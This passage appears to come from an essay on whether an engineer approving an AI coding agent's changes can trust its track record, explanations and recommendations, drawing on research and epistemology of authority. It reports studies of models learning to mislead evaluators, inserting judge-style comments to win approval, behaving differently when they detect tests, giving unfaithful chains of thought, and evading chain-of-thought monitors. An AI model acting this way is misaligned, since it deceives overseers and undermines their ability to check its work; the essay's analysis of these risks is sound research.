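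There are serious doubts about how far these results generalise. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and especially likely to produce this result. In the reading task, the reward model never saw the passage, and the model in training usually saw too little of it to work out the answer. Training under those conditions could only teach the model to sound right. When they fixed these problems in one experiment and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose to over 70%. They did not repeat the human evaluation, and they accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

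The original team replied that a judge without the passage was meant to represent people who have no time to check it. That is reasonable to study, but the paper made a broader claim, presenting the effect as a product of standard training. The experiment is better evidence about what can happen when a reward cannot reflect correctness at all.

Later work has found the same pattern with an AI judge instead of people. Kenton and colleagues trained a model to get a weaker model to accept its answers to mathematical problems as correct. The weaker model's approval rose while the answers became less accurate, and the weaker model got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Less than a third of the way through training, the stronger model was inserting comments written as if by the judge into about 90% of its answers.

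The researchers then added a critic, which they rewarded for convincing the judge that an answer was wrong. The judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and accuracy peaked at about 75% rather than 73% and did not collapse afterwards. This is encouraging, but in early trials the critic also learned to convince the judge by writing at length, and the researchers had to limit it to 150 words. They could see this only because they had the correct answers. They point out that a developer without those answers cannot tell when approval and accuracy begin to diverge.

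People may be harder to fool than a small model, but there is some evidence that tricks learned on simulated audiences also work on real ones. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained a model to write product descriptions that simulated customers liked, and real people preferred its descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This measures what people find appealing, and a more appealing description isn't necessarily false.

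### Records earned under test

An organisation can also test an agent before relying on it, using cases whose answers the testers can check. But the testers assume that the agent will behave the same way on real work, which is doubtful if it can tell when it is being tested.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether each of a set of transcripts came from a test or from real use. It scored them by AUROC, which here is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real exchange. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three commercial developers scored higher than its predecessors.

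This shows what models can do when someone asks them. Unprompted, they might not consider whether they are being tested, or doing so might not change their behaviour. The scores are also reliable only if the models answered honestly. But Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering a model's internal signals of being tested changed its safety-related behaviour. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

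A model can also learn to adjust to how strict its evaluator is. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) taught models to do this deliberately by attaching labels that described the evaluator's strictness. With labels for strict evaluators, models agreed with a false claim 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% after ordinary training on the same flawed reward, although three of the nine training runs did not show the benefit. The error rate rose as the labels implied a more lenient evaluator. The method is intended to get better work out of models, but it also illustrates how an agent could earn a good record with careful reviewers and do worse with an engineer who has twenty minutes to review its work.

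The engineer is therefore better off with a log of the agent's real work at her company than with a score from the supplier's tests. If the 95% came from those tests, the agent's success rate on her refunds could be lower, and she couldn't tell that from the score.

### Choosing experts and choosing systems

People have long relied on experts whose reasoning they cannot follow. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between two experts who disagree: their arguments, whether other experts agree with them, assessments by people qualified to judge their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, argues that the way people rely on experts can guide the use of AI systems that nobody fully understands. Patients trust doctors mainly because institutions check who may practise, not because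 they follow the medical reasoning or have faith in doctors' goodness. Ross sees no reason why similar institutions could not check AI.

Track records carry over well from human experts to AI. They can even be more extensive for AI, because a developer can test the same agent on 10,000 cases with known answers, which would be impractical with a surgeon. However, Ross notes that society learned to trust its credentialing institutions through their repeated success over a long history, while its experience with opaque AI is short and mixed. She tentatively suggests measuring an AI system's history in "epochs", which are passes through its training data. This seems a poor substitute because, unlike another decade of medical practice, another pass through the same data does not expose the system to new outcomes.

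Credentials are harder to transfer from people to AI models. A doctor who passed her examinations last year is still the same doctor, but a supplier can replace a model overnight and keep its name. A model may also detect that it is being examined and behave differently. Licensing each version separately could solve the replacement problem, but would require a new assessment for every update.

Agreement among experts is useful only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman points out that a guru's followers add nothing to what the guru says if they would repeat it whether or not it was true. If two agents each have a likelihood ratio of 19 and err independently, their joint recommendation has a ratio of 361. If the second copies the first, the ratio is still 19. Ross therefore proposes comparing models with different designs and different training data. Coding agents that learned from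 much the same public code will probably share some mistakes, so the ratio for such a pair would be between 19 and 361.

Interests also matter, mostly the developer's. An agent earns no fee for a merged change, but its developer profits if customers are satisfied. Training an agent on approval resembles paying a surgeon for each satisfied patient, which would give patients a reason to seek a second opinion.

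A layperson can rarely judge experts' arguments on their merits, so Goldman suggests looking for indirect signs, such as which expert answers the other's objections better. These signs are less reliable for a system trained for approval, since it may have learned to produce them whether or not its answer is right. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, evaluators found the trained model's fabricated evidence more convincing than the earlier model's, and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent.

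## Whether an explanation gives the approver the missing reasons

The agent's summary also explains the change it recommends. A recommendation and a track record cannot give the engineer reasons that concern the code itself. An explanation might, depending on what kind it is and how much of it she can check.

### Two jobs for an explanation

Suppose someone asks an AI system whether 8,633 is prime, and it answers that it isn't, because 8,633 = 89 × 97. Few people could find these factors in their heads, but most can multiply them on paper in a minute. Anyone who does so knows that the number isn't prime and why. It makes no difference whether the system calculated the factors, remembered them or guessed, just as the validity of a proof doesn't depend on who wrote it.

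Suppose the system answers that 8,633 isn't prime because it tried every number up to 92 and one of them divided it exactly. The system doesn't name that factor for the user to check. If it really did try those numbers, the user has a good reason to trust the answer. Otherwise, the explanation gives her no support, even though the answer is right.

The factors are a justification. A justification can give the approver first-order reasons by presenting facts that support the output and that she can check. These facts have to be true and relevant, but they need not describe how the system reached the output. The story about trying every number is a process report, which is meant to support trust in the source and so gives her source-based reasons at best. It has to be faithful, meaning that it accurately describes what produced the output.

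Some explanations can be read either as evidence about the case or as a report of how the system reached its output. If a system writes that a patient has pneumonia because of a shadow on the left lung, a physician can look for the shadow and decide what it means. That helps her with this patient even if the system relied on something irrelevant, such as the type of scanner. But if it did, and she concludes from the explanation that the system is good at reading shadows, she will be wrong about what to expect with the next patient.

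### Justifying an output that nobody can explain

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that people should ask for justifications of AI decisions and worry less about explanations. They mainly criticise software such as LIME, which explains a complicated model's individual decisions by fitting a simple model around each one. If a bank's system refuses Steve a loan, LIME might find a simple formula that gives the same result, and report that a higher income would have changed it. For another applicant, Stacey, it would produce a different formula, because a simple formula that matches the bank's system near one applicant may not match it elsewhere.

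Babic and colleagues distinguish motivating reasons, which move an agent to a decision, from normative reasons, which count in favor of it. Software like LIME is meant to give something like the system's motivating reasons, but it fails because the system never used the formula that LIME produces. A justification needs only normative reasons, which people can state and assess without knowing what moved the system. For example, a hospital can ask whether a patient's place in the queue for a kidney reflects his need and his chance of surviving surgery. Babic and colleagues conclude that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it.

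They compare this with an appeal in an American court. The appeals judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not whether they were his real reasons. The trial judge may be a former prosecutor who favours the police, but his decision can stand if the written opinion supports it.

The comparison works well for the parts of a decision that the reviewer can check. However, the appeals judge normally defers to the trial judge on which witnesses were credible. Babic and colleagues admit in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would be relevant, and call this an extreme exception. But a bribe matters largely because it casts doubt on findings that the appeals judge has to take on trust. The engineer takes most of the 4,000 lines on trust, so she has more reason than an appeals judge to care about what produced them.

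There is also a gap between an output's being justifiable and the approver's being able to justify it. If the refund code works, its working justifies merging the change, and a colleague with a free week could show this. The engineer can't, so the justification exists but she does not have it. (Babic and colleagues also think that people should generally write the justifications, because machines are bad at choosing between competing values. This worry has less force for refunds, where the main question is factual.)

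### Why people's stated reasons can tell others more

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, responds to a popular argument that human decisions are just as opaque as AI decisions. According to this argument, people often invent reasons after the fact, so it would be unfair to expect more of machines. Some of the evidence comes from "choice blindness" experiments, in which participants chose the face they found more attractive from two photographs. The experimenter then secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to explain their choice. Most did not notice the swap and sincerely gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected.

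Peters is more interested in participants' later choices, in which they kept selecting the face they had given reasons for. In a similar experiment on political opinions, the changed opinions lasted at least a week, especially among people who had defended them with reasons. Peters infers that giving a reason is partly a commitment, because people try to act consistently with the reasons they have given and others criticise them if they don't. So a stated reason that did not explain someone's first decision can come to explain later ones.

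According to Peters, AI explanations lack this regulative function. In his example, a system uses prisoners' ethnicity to predict whether they will reoffend, while a separate program explains the predictions by citing their age. The explanation looks plausible because age and ethnicity are correlated in the records. But it has no effect on the system, which will keep using ethnicity until a programmer notices. A person who had cited age would be under some pressure to rely on age the next time. Peters claims only that this pressure sometimes makes human decisions more transparent, since people also break their commitments.

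This doesn't refute the argument for justifiability, since the factors of 8,633 are just as good a justification if the system never mentions factors again. But it matters to anyone who treats an explanation as a guide to later outputs. If a colleague tells the engineer that he kept card numbers out of the error messages because customers' data should stay private, she can reasonably expect him to do the same next month. She needs some other reason to expect this of the agent, even if it writes the same sentence.

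Peters was writing about explanation programs that are separate from the system making the decision. A language model can write both the output and the explanation, and its earlier text influences its later text, so an explanation can partly regulate what the model writes later in the same piece of work. This effect would normally disappear in a new session without a record of the explanation, though developers might change that by giving models memory or training them to be consistent.

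### Whether models' explanations are faithful

One way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps to predict what the model does next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this with 18 models. A model answered a question, such as whether a certain patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. A second model then predicted the first model's answer about a patient who differed in one or two respects, once with the explanation and once without. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

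gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raised accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain would be 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

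However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five of the models making predictions got the answer wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, which contradicted that principle.

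So explanations can be informative without the commitment Peters describes. But Mayne and colleagues used models to make the predictions, and an engineer might learn more or less from the same explanations. They also did not compare the models' explanations with people's.

Other experiments introduce a cause for a model's answer and check whether the model mentions it. Many models write out a chain of thought, or intermediate steps, before giving a final answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 models with publicly available parameters and added hints that pointed to an answer, such as a professor's opinion or supposedly leaked information. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Among the types of hint, the rate was lowest, at 35.5%, for hints that the model had given a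 certain answer before. These figures depend on what counts as an acknowledgement, and three methods of deciding this gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases.

In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young examined 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong answer that a hint suggested. He compared the chain of thought with the answer a user would see by searching both for words related to the hint.

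| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Both | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |

This method is crude because a word like "pattern" can appear for other reasons, some models may have chosen the wrong answer without the hint's help, and a short answer omits most of what came before it. But the differences between hints are suggestive. When models followed a professor's opinion, words about the professor appeared in both the chain of thought and the answer 58.8% of the time. When they followed improperly obtained information, related words appeared only in the chain of thought 62.7% of the time. Someone who reads only an agent's final summary could therefore miss the influences that would worry her most.

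Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for similar problems without them in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of questions with opposite answers, asking each question ten times. For example, when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash usually said no, explaining that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked the reverse, it usually said no again, explaining that "south of" means little for places on different continents. A reader who saw only one of these explanations might be satisfied with it.

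Between 0.04% and 13.5% of pairs showed a systematic contradiction of this kind, with the lowest rates in models trained to reason at length. These models are now well over a year old. The researchers suspect that the models were already biased towards yes or no and produced arguments to fit, though they accept that different wordings might simply have led the models to recall different facts. They also found that models sometimes reached correct answers to hard mathematical problems through steps that did not follow, and classified the same steps as illogical when asked separately. These explanations are unfaithful, and they also fail to justify the answers. A mathematician could find the illogical step without knowing anything about the model, but the journal editor in the earlier example could not.

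A more capable model does not necessarily have a more revealing chain of thought. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had lower "monitorability" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is roughly how well a reader of a model's chain of thought can detect misbehaviour. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. The model card calls the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's article *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

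OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also says Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor to break safety and security rules. The tests therefore don't show that Astra hides things from ordinary users, but they weaken the case for treating a chain of thought as a process report, because it may omit an incriminating step.

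### How people respond to explanations

An explanation can also influence an approver without giving her a reason. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz had someone ask to go ahead of people who were about to use a photocopier. When the person asked to copy five pages, 60% agreed if they heard no reason, 94% if the person claimed to be in a rush, and 93% if the person said "because I have to make copies", which told them nothing new. When the person asked to copy twenty pages, 24% agreed whether they heard that empty reason or none, and 42% agreed if the person claimed to be in a rush.

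Malin Eiband and colleagues tried something similar with software in 2019. Thirty people used a prototype that recommended meals with no explanation, a real explanation or an empty one. They reported similar levels of trust with the empty explanations and the real ones. This was a small laboratory study of how much people said they trusted the software, so it is only weak evidence about what a professional would approve.

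The photocopier results suggest that people look more closely at reasons when more is at stake. A fault in the payments code could be expensive, which should make the engineer more careful, but approving a change takes only a click. If thirty more changes are waiting, she may give the explanation as little scrutiny as people gave the reason for copying five pages.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that chains of thought create a particular risk of deference. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make a system seem like something that thinks. In their view, this impression makes deference possible but does not cause it by itself, since people don't defer to everyone who thinks. They defer if they also believe that the system is more expert than they are.

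Their paper is an argument with no new experiment, but it cites several earlier ones. In one, apparent supporting content raised trust even when it was random. In another, some participants who saw explanations that contradicted known medical facts commented that "the model must know something I don't". A third compared lay people with primary care physicians on skin diagnoses and found that lay people were more prone to follow the system's errors, while experienced physicians were more resilient. This fits the idea that an explanation is safer for readers who can check it.

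Lack and colleagues conclude that people should be discouraged from asking models to give reasons for their outputs. This seems too sweeping, because it would also rule out asking for the factors of 8,633. But they are right that faithfulness wouldn't solve the whole problem. A faithful explanation of a wrong answer accurately describes how the system went wrong, but a reader may still find it convincing.

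Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld offer a more useful test in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). In earlier experiments, explanations had often failed to help people and AI systems make better decisions together than either could alone. Fok and Weld propose that explanations help only to the extent that they let a person verify the system's answer, and that most explanations do not. They add that in many tasks the answer is hard to verify, however good the explanation is. The theory is an interpretation of other people's experiments, and it may be too strict, since a faithful process report could help someone decide when to trust a system. But it explains the difference between the two answers about 8,633.

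### What the engineer can use

Suppose the agent's summary contains the sentence "The new refund logic is robust because it processes refunds reliably." Like the request to make copies, it has the form of a reason but almost no content. It might reassure the engineer, but she learns from it only that the agent rates the change highly, which she already knew from the recommendation.

An agent might write in a process report, "I considered every edge case before settling on this design." If the report were faithful, it would give the approver a source-based reason to trust the code. But she can't tell whether it is, and an agent that had learned to win approval might write the same thing about any change. An unflattering report might help her more, such as one saying that the agent guessed how the company rounds refunds in foreign currencies. An agent trained for approval has little to gain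 from inventing a weakness, and she would know to check the rounding.

The sentence closest to the factors would be something like "Line 2,310 rejects any refund larger than the original payment". If true, it states a first-order reason to merge, but she has only the agent's word for it until she opens the file. She can check the line in a minute, and if it does what the agent claims, she can act on the reason itself without knowing why the agent wrote the line.

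Even a true and checkable sentence can mislead the approver by what it leaves out. If the agent chooses which lines to mention, it may direct her to its best work, and an agent trained on approval would have an incentive to do so. The lines she checks would then be unrepresentative of the other 3,990 or so, and she would do better to pick lines at random.

A claim about the whole change is more useful if she can test it quickly. The agent might write that only three places in the change move money, and name them. She can search the code for calls to the payment system in a minute or two, then read the three places closely. The search could miss an indirect call, so she still relies partly on the agent. But if the search finds a fourth place, she has a first-order reason to examine the refunds more closely and a source-based reason to doubt the rest of the summary.

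## How a recommendation combines with the approver's own judgement

Suppose the payments company adds a second AI system, which reads each change and recommends merging it or holding it back. It recommends merging the 4,000 lines. The engineer has spent her twenty minutes on the code that issues refunds, and she thinks it rounds some refunds wrongly, though she isn't sure. She could set her doubt aside because the system is more likely to be right than she is, or she could weigh the doubt against the recommendation.

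On the pre-emption view, an authority's verdict replaces the approver's own reasons, so she should set aside any doubt she has about the output. On the total-evidence view, she should weigh the verdict together with her own reasons, even if the verdict counts for much more. The idea of pre-emption comes from the philosophy of law, where it helps explain why people should sometimes obey others.

### Raz on authority

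In *The Problem of Authority*, Joseph Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting his will to someone else's, and calls his answer the service conception. Suppose two business partners disagree about how to divide their profits and let an arbitrator decide. Her decision should reflect reasons that already apply to the partners, such as how much each put into the business. Her authority is justified if they will conform better to those reasons by following her decision than by following their own judgement. The partners should then act on her decision in place of the reasons she has weighed. A partner who obeys only when he thinks she weighed them correctly is still relying on his own judgement, so he gains nothing from arbitration.

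Raz adds that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Placani criticises this condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, where she takes it to require that people can form reliable beliefs about the authority. If the condition also applies to AI systems, following a reliable system is justified only if the engineer can know that it is reliable.

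### From obeying to believing

The system's recommendation is a claim about the code, not an order, so the engineer needs an account of when to believe such claims. In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski argues that we should treat someone as an authority if we conscientiously judge that we are more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out ourselves. The fact that they believe something then replaces all our other reasons for and against believing it. According to a review of the book, Zagzebski thinks even an object can be an authority, so an AI system could presumably qualify.

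Dormandy (2017) points out in *Epistemic Authority* that Zagzebski's view goes further than Raz's. Raz excludes only reasons against doing what an authority directs, while Zagzebski's view also replaces the reasons that support what the authority believes. For Raz, people can still refrain from killing because it is wrong, even though the law forbids it, and he thinks it is better if they do.

A person who defers in this way can still respond to reasons indirectly. If the arbitrator's decision reflects what each partner contributed, a partner who follows it does what those contributions support, although he hasn't weighed them himself. Likewise, if the refund code were broken, a reliable system would probably recommend holding the change back, and an engineer who follows the system would do so. Her approvals would therefore depend on the quality of the code. *Expertise and Authority* (2019)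 similarly describes human experts as mediating between the evidence and people who lack their skills.

This can fail in two ways. The system may respond to something other than quality. For example, if its developers trained it on reviewers' approval, it may respond to how good a change looks. Or the engineer may be disposed to follow the system whatever its record. Her approvals then still depend on the code for as long as the system works well, but she is lucky to be following a good system. To respond to reasons herself, even indirectly, she must be disposed to stop following it if she learns that its record has got worse.

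### The case for pre-emption

Zagzebski's main argument, taken from Raz, is about track records. Suppose that half of all changes are sound, that the system's verdict is right 90% of the time, and that the engineer's verdict after twenty minutes is right 70% of the time. (Someone would have to check earlier cases to establish these figures.) If the engineer always follows the system, she will be right 90% of the time. If she follows her own view whenever they disagree, she will be right 70% of the time. If she does so in a random half of the disagreements, she will be right 80% of the time. Raz concludes that she can match the authority's performance only by letting its judgement replace hers.

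The argument counts against giving one's own judgement too much weight, but not against giving it any, so it shows less than Zagzebski needs. An engineer who weighs her doubts might find that the recommendation outweighs them every time, in which case she too would be right 90% of the time. The argument also relies on averages. Her 70% may combine cases in which she is nearly guessing with a few in which she has found an obvious fault, and in those few she might do better than the system.

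Constantin and Grundmann give a different argument in *Epistemic Authority*. Learning what an authority believes usually gives a layperson reason to think that the authority has evaluated the layperson's own evidence better than he could. This reason is an "undercutting defeater", which removes the support that evidence seemed to give a conclusion without being evidence for the opposite conclusion. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann gives the example of Fred, who sees widgets that look red and then learns from a trustworthy colleague that they are under a red light. The widgets may still be red, but Fred can no longer rely on how they look. Similarly, if the system has examined the rounding and still recommends merging, the engineer has reason to think that she misread the code. This argument is stronger than the one from track records because it explains why her doubt should lose its force,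 but it works only if the system did examine the rounding.

### Objections and replies

Jäger (2022), in a handbook chapter called *Epistemic Authority*, objects that authorities don't know everything. He retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated that he should fly a certain route at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to take another route at 5,500 feet, and set off without explaining why. Bocheński followed. Jäger thinks the story suggests that Bocheński had good reasons that the instructor didn't know. If so, the instructor could not have taken them into account in reaching his verdict.

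Constantin and Grundmann reply that a question leaves an authority's domain when a layperson's method for answering it is at least as good as hers, so there is nothing to pre-empt. If an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible tonight, a layperson who sees a clear sky with no comet should trust his eyes. Jäger finds this odd, because the astronomer would also lose her authority if the layperson looked up and saw the comet. This may be less strange than it sounds, since nobody has shown that she is unreliable and the layperson no longer needs her on this question. But the reply doesn't help Bocheński, whose reasons might be good even though he is a worse pilot than his instructor.

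Jäger also argues that authorities often give people understanding as well as true beliefs. Teachers usually want pupils to see where their reasoning went wrong, which pupils can't do if they have discarded it. Zagzebski can reply that replacing a reason doesn't mean ignoring it, so a pupil can study his old reasons without basing his belief on them. Jäger doubts that people can do this with reasons they still think are good.

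Jennifer Lackey's objections concern bad authorities. If a doctor recommends taking 4,000 pills an hour, the patient should refuse, but pre-emption seems to take away her reasons for refusing. Grundmann replies that an expert's verdict pre-empts only reasons that belong to the expert's domain. The patient can still use other evidence, such as whether other doctors disagree. He adds that a verdict can seem absurd and still be true. Suppose someone adds 12 metres to a rope that fits tightly around the equator. Most people expect almost no gap between the rope and the ground, but it would be about 1.9 metres all the way round (12 ÷ 2π). The engineer should be slow to reject a change only because it looks bizarre.

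Lackey also describes people who grow up among extremists and sincerely judge the group's leaders to be authorities. If they followed pre-emption, they would give up the doubts that might lead them to leave. Jäger observes that this problem disappears if an authority must in fact be better informed, because the leaders then don't count as authorities. This requirement protects the definition of authority, but it doesn't help the people in the group, who think their leaders meet it. The engineer has the same problem if everyone at her company trusts an unreliable system. Lackey (2016), in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, concludes that no general policy is right. People should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own with them.

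Dormandy concentrates on cases in which the recommendation agrees with the person's own judgement. A hiker who has read about Alpine flowers believes that the purple ones in a meadow are Bavarian gentians, and a botanist then confirms it. Zagzebski's view is that she should now believe it only because the botanist does. Dormandy argues that this makes her belief less stable. If the botanist turns out to be a fraud, a hiker who kept her own reasons still has some grounds for her belief, while one who set them aside may have forgotten them. Keeping her own reasons alongside the botanist's word can also entitle her to more confidence than either gives alone.

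The usual reply is that this counts the same reason twice, since the botanist has presumably considered whatever the hiker read. Dormandy answers that what she read is still separate information for her, since exposing the botanist would not undermine it. This seems right if the hiker did her reading independently. Dormandy makes an exception for a reason that someone learned from the authority. Let p be the claim in question, a the fact that the authority believes it, and r the further reason. Then

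Pr(p | a and r) = Pr(p | a),

so r adds nothing. The same goes for anything in the system's report that the engineer hasn't checked in the code.

Dormandy gives much less weight to reasons against an authority's verdict. She thinks they have no force at all next to a true authority's belief, and that pre-empting them would be "like muzzling a toothless dog". If the engineer's doubt keeps some force, the system is better informed than the engineer but is not an authority for her in the full sense. Dormandy mentions someone who is right 60% of the time and disagrees with an adviser who is right 70% of the time. That person may do best to suspend judgement if they strongly want to avoid false beliefs. The adviser would be right in only about 61% of their disagreements, assuming even prior odds and independent errors.

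### Lange on deferring to AI

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) applies this debate to AI systems that are much better placed than their users to find the truth in some domain. He thinks that pre-emption looks especially attractive for such systems, because they can be very accurate and don't get tired, but that the objections to it also grow stronger.

The first objection was that authorities don't know everything. Lange expects users to overlook this with AI, because they tend to assume that a system with an impressive record and hidden reasoning already accounts for whatever they know. The second was that pre-emption can keep people deferring to bad authorities. AI systems can shape what users see without the users noticing, and they lack the signs that might reveal an unreliable human, such as hesitation or an incoherent argument. The last was that pre-emption requires people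 to give up their own reasons. A human expert can usually offer other reasons in return, but a doctor who defers to an opaque diagnostic system gets only a diagnosis.

These points apply more to a system that outputs only a label than to one that writes explanations. A coding agent can report that it guessed how to round a refund, although its explanations may not reflect how it actually reached its output. Lange's first point is also mainly about psychology. If users wrongly assume that a system has considered everything, that is a good reason not to tell them to pre-empt, but it doesn't show that pre-emption would be wrong for a user who knew how reliable the system was and what it had considered.

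Lange prefers a total-evidence view, on which a user should treat the system's output as one contributing reason and combine it with her own. He turns this into a rule. The user should withhold or revisit deference if any of four conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or makes recurring errors.
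- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees with it.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, she should defer.

This rule is closer to pre-emption than Lange suggests. The first three conditions concern the source, and Grundmann, who defends pre-emption, also allows laypeople to take other experts' disagreement into account. Only the last condition allows a reason about the subject matter to count. If the system probably did consider the rounding, no condition applies to the engineer's doubt, so under this rule she should defer, but under Lange's definition of the total-evidence view she should weigh the doubt.

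### Whether the approver can tell when to withhold deference

Lange thinks his account supports human oversight without relying on moral or political values, because somebody has to notice when the conditions hold. An approver who can't verify the output may not be able to do this.

An approver can often recognise a domain mismatch without checking the output. If the supplier tested the system only on changes to websites, she can see that a change to payments code falls outside that testing. But she can't always see the mismatch. For example, a patient may have a rare disease that was missing from the system's training data, and the physician may need a blood test result she doesn't have to find that out.

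Recurring errors are harder for the approver to detect because she can't recognise them in the outputs she approves. She needs customers to complain or colleagues to check a sample. Lange's rule relies on users noticing signs of failure, which is awkward because he also argues that AI systems give few such signs.

Disagreement is easier to find, because she only has to compare two verdicts. If she runs a second system that is also right 90% of the time and errs independently, the two will disagree on 18% of changes, and when they do, each is equally likely to be right. She still needs a good record for both systems to know that they are comparably reliable.

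She may also have evidence that the system lacks. Suppose she heard in a meeting that the company will start paying refunds in yen next week, and nobody has written this down. She can be confident that the system didn't consider it. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, says that someone who fully defers to an adviser's judgement should believe what she expects the adviser would believe if the adviser had her extra evidence. With an AI system she may not have to guess, because she can add the fact about yen and run the review again. Lange suggests prompting for an updated assessment in this way.

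Her doubt about the rounding is different because it rests on code that the system has read. The system may have considered the rounding and found nothing wrong, or it may have missed the problem. She might learn which from its report, if she could rely on it. So she can apply much of Lange's rule without verifying the change, but mostly by using records other people keep, and the rule helps least with the doubt she actually has.

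### A worked example

The earlier figures show what such a doubt is worth. Half of the changes are sound, the system is right 90% of the time and the engineer 70% of the time. Suppose that these rates are the same for sound and faulty changes, and that the two make their mistakes independently. Of 100 changes, on average:

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer right | 63 | 7 |
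| Engineer wrong | 27 | 3 |

The approver and the system agree about 66 changes and are right about 63 of these, so a shared verdict is right with probability 63/66, or about 0.95. They disagree about the other 34, and the system is right about 27 of these, so its verdict is right with probability 27/34, or about 0.79, when they disagree.

The system's verdict is the more probable one whether or not the engineer agrees with it, so if she only has to pick a verdict, she should side with the system on both views. But her confidence in that verdict is 90% every time if she pre-empts, whereas if she weighs her own judgement too, it is 95% when they agree and 79% when they don't.

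Suppose the company asks her to send a change to a colleague, who has a week to check it, whenever she is less than 85% confident in the verdict. If she pre-empts, she will never send any. If she weighs her own view, she will send the 34 changes on which she and the system disagree, which include 7 of its 10 mistakes. If the colleague is always right, 3 mistakes will remain instead of 10. Sending 34 changes at random would leave between 6 and 7. Her judgement is therefore useful for finding the system's mistakes, even though she would do worse if she overruled the system herself. Checking the 34 changes would take 34 weeks of the colleague's time, which may be more than the company will allow.

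The two views can also lead to different decisions when she can't escalate. As before, merging is worthwhile when the odds that the change is sound exceed the ratio of harm to benefit. If a fault would do five times as much harm as a sound change does good, those odds must exceed 5 to 1. When the system recommends merging, she will put them at 9 to 1 if she pre-empts, so she should merge. If she weighs a doubt of her own, she will put them at 27 to 7, or a little under 4 to 1, so she should hold the change back.

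Escalating is worthwhile only because her doubt makes the system's verdict less likely to be right. This counts against a defender of pre-emption who says that her doubt bears on whether to escalate and not on whether the change is sound. A better defence is to deny, as Dormandy does, that a system with this record is a full authority for someone who is right 70% of the time. Pre-emption would then apply to far fewer systems.

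### When the approver and the system make the same mistakes

The example optimistically assumes that the engineer is no more likely to be wrong when the system is wrong. They may both rely on the same incomplete tests, and a fault that is hard for the system to detect may also be hard for her to detect. If she reads the system's report before judging for herself, she may repeat its mistakes.

Suppose the approver is still right 70% of the time and the system 90%, but they share more of their mistakes. If she is wrong about 30% of the changes the system gets wrong, their errors are independent, because she is wrong about 30% of all changes.

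| Share of the system's mistakes that the engineer also makes | How often they disagree | Chance they are right when they agree | Chance the system is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (independent) | 34% | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 30% | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 20% | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Her doubt becomes less informative as the overlap grows. Above about 57% overlap, the system is right in more than 85% of their disagreements, so she would no longer escalate any of them. At 75%, her view is no evidence either way about whether the system is right, and pre-emption gives exactly the right figure. If she makes every mistake that the system makes, she disagrees with it only when she is wrong. Her disagreement is then conclusive evidence that the system is right, and her agreement makes it slightly less likely to be right.

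This makes the dispute about pre-emption partly empirical. Constantin and Grundmann's argument is most convincing when the system has already extracted everything useful from the engineer's evidence, as in the 75% row. Dormandy's argument for keeping one's own reasons is more convincing when those reasons are independent. A company could estimate the overlap by recording reviewers' verdicts before they see the recommendation, then comparing both with the results of a thorough check. Recording verdicts first would also prevent the recommendation from influencing them, but it would not help if the code misleads both the reviewer and the system.

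### An approver with no view of her own

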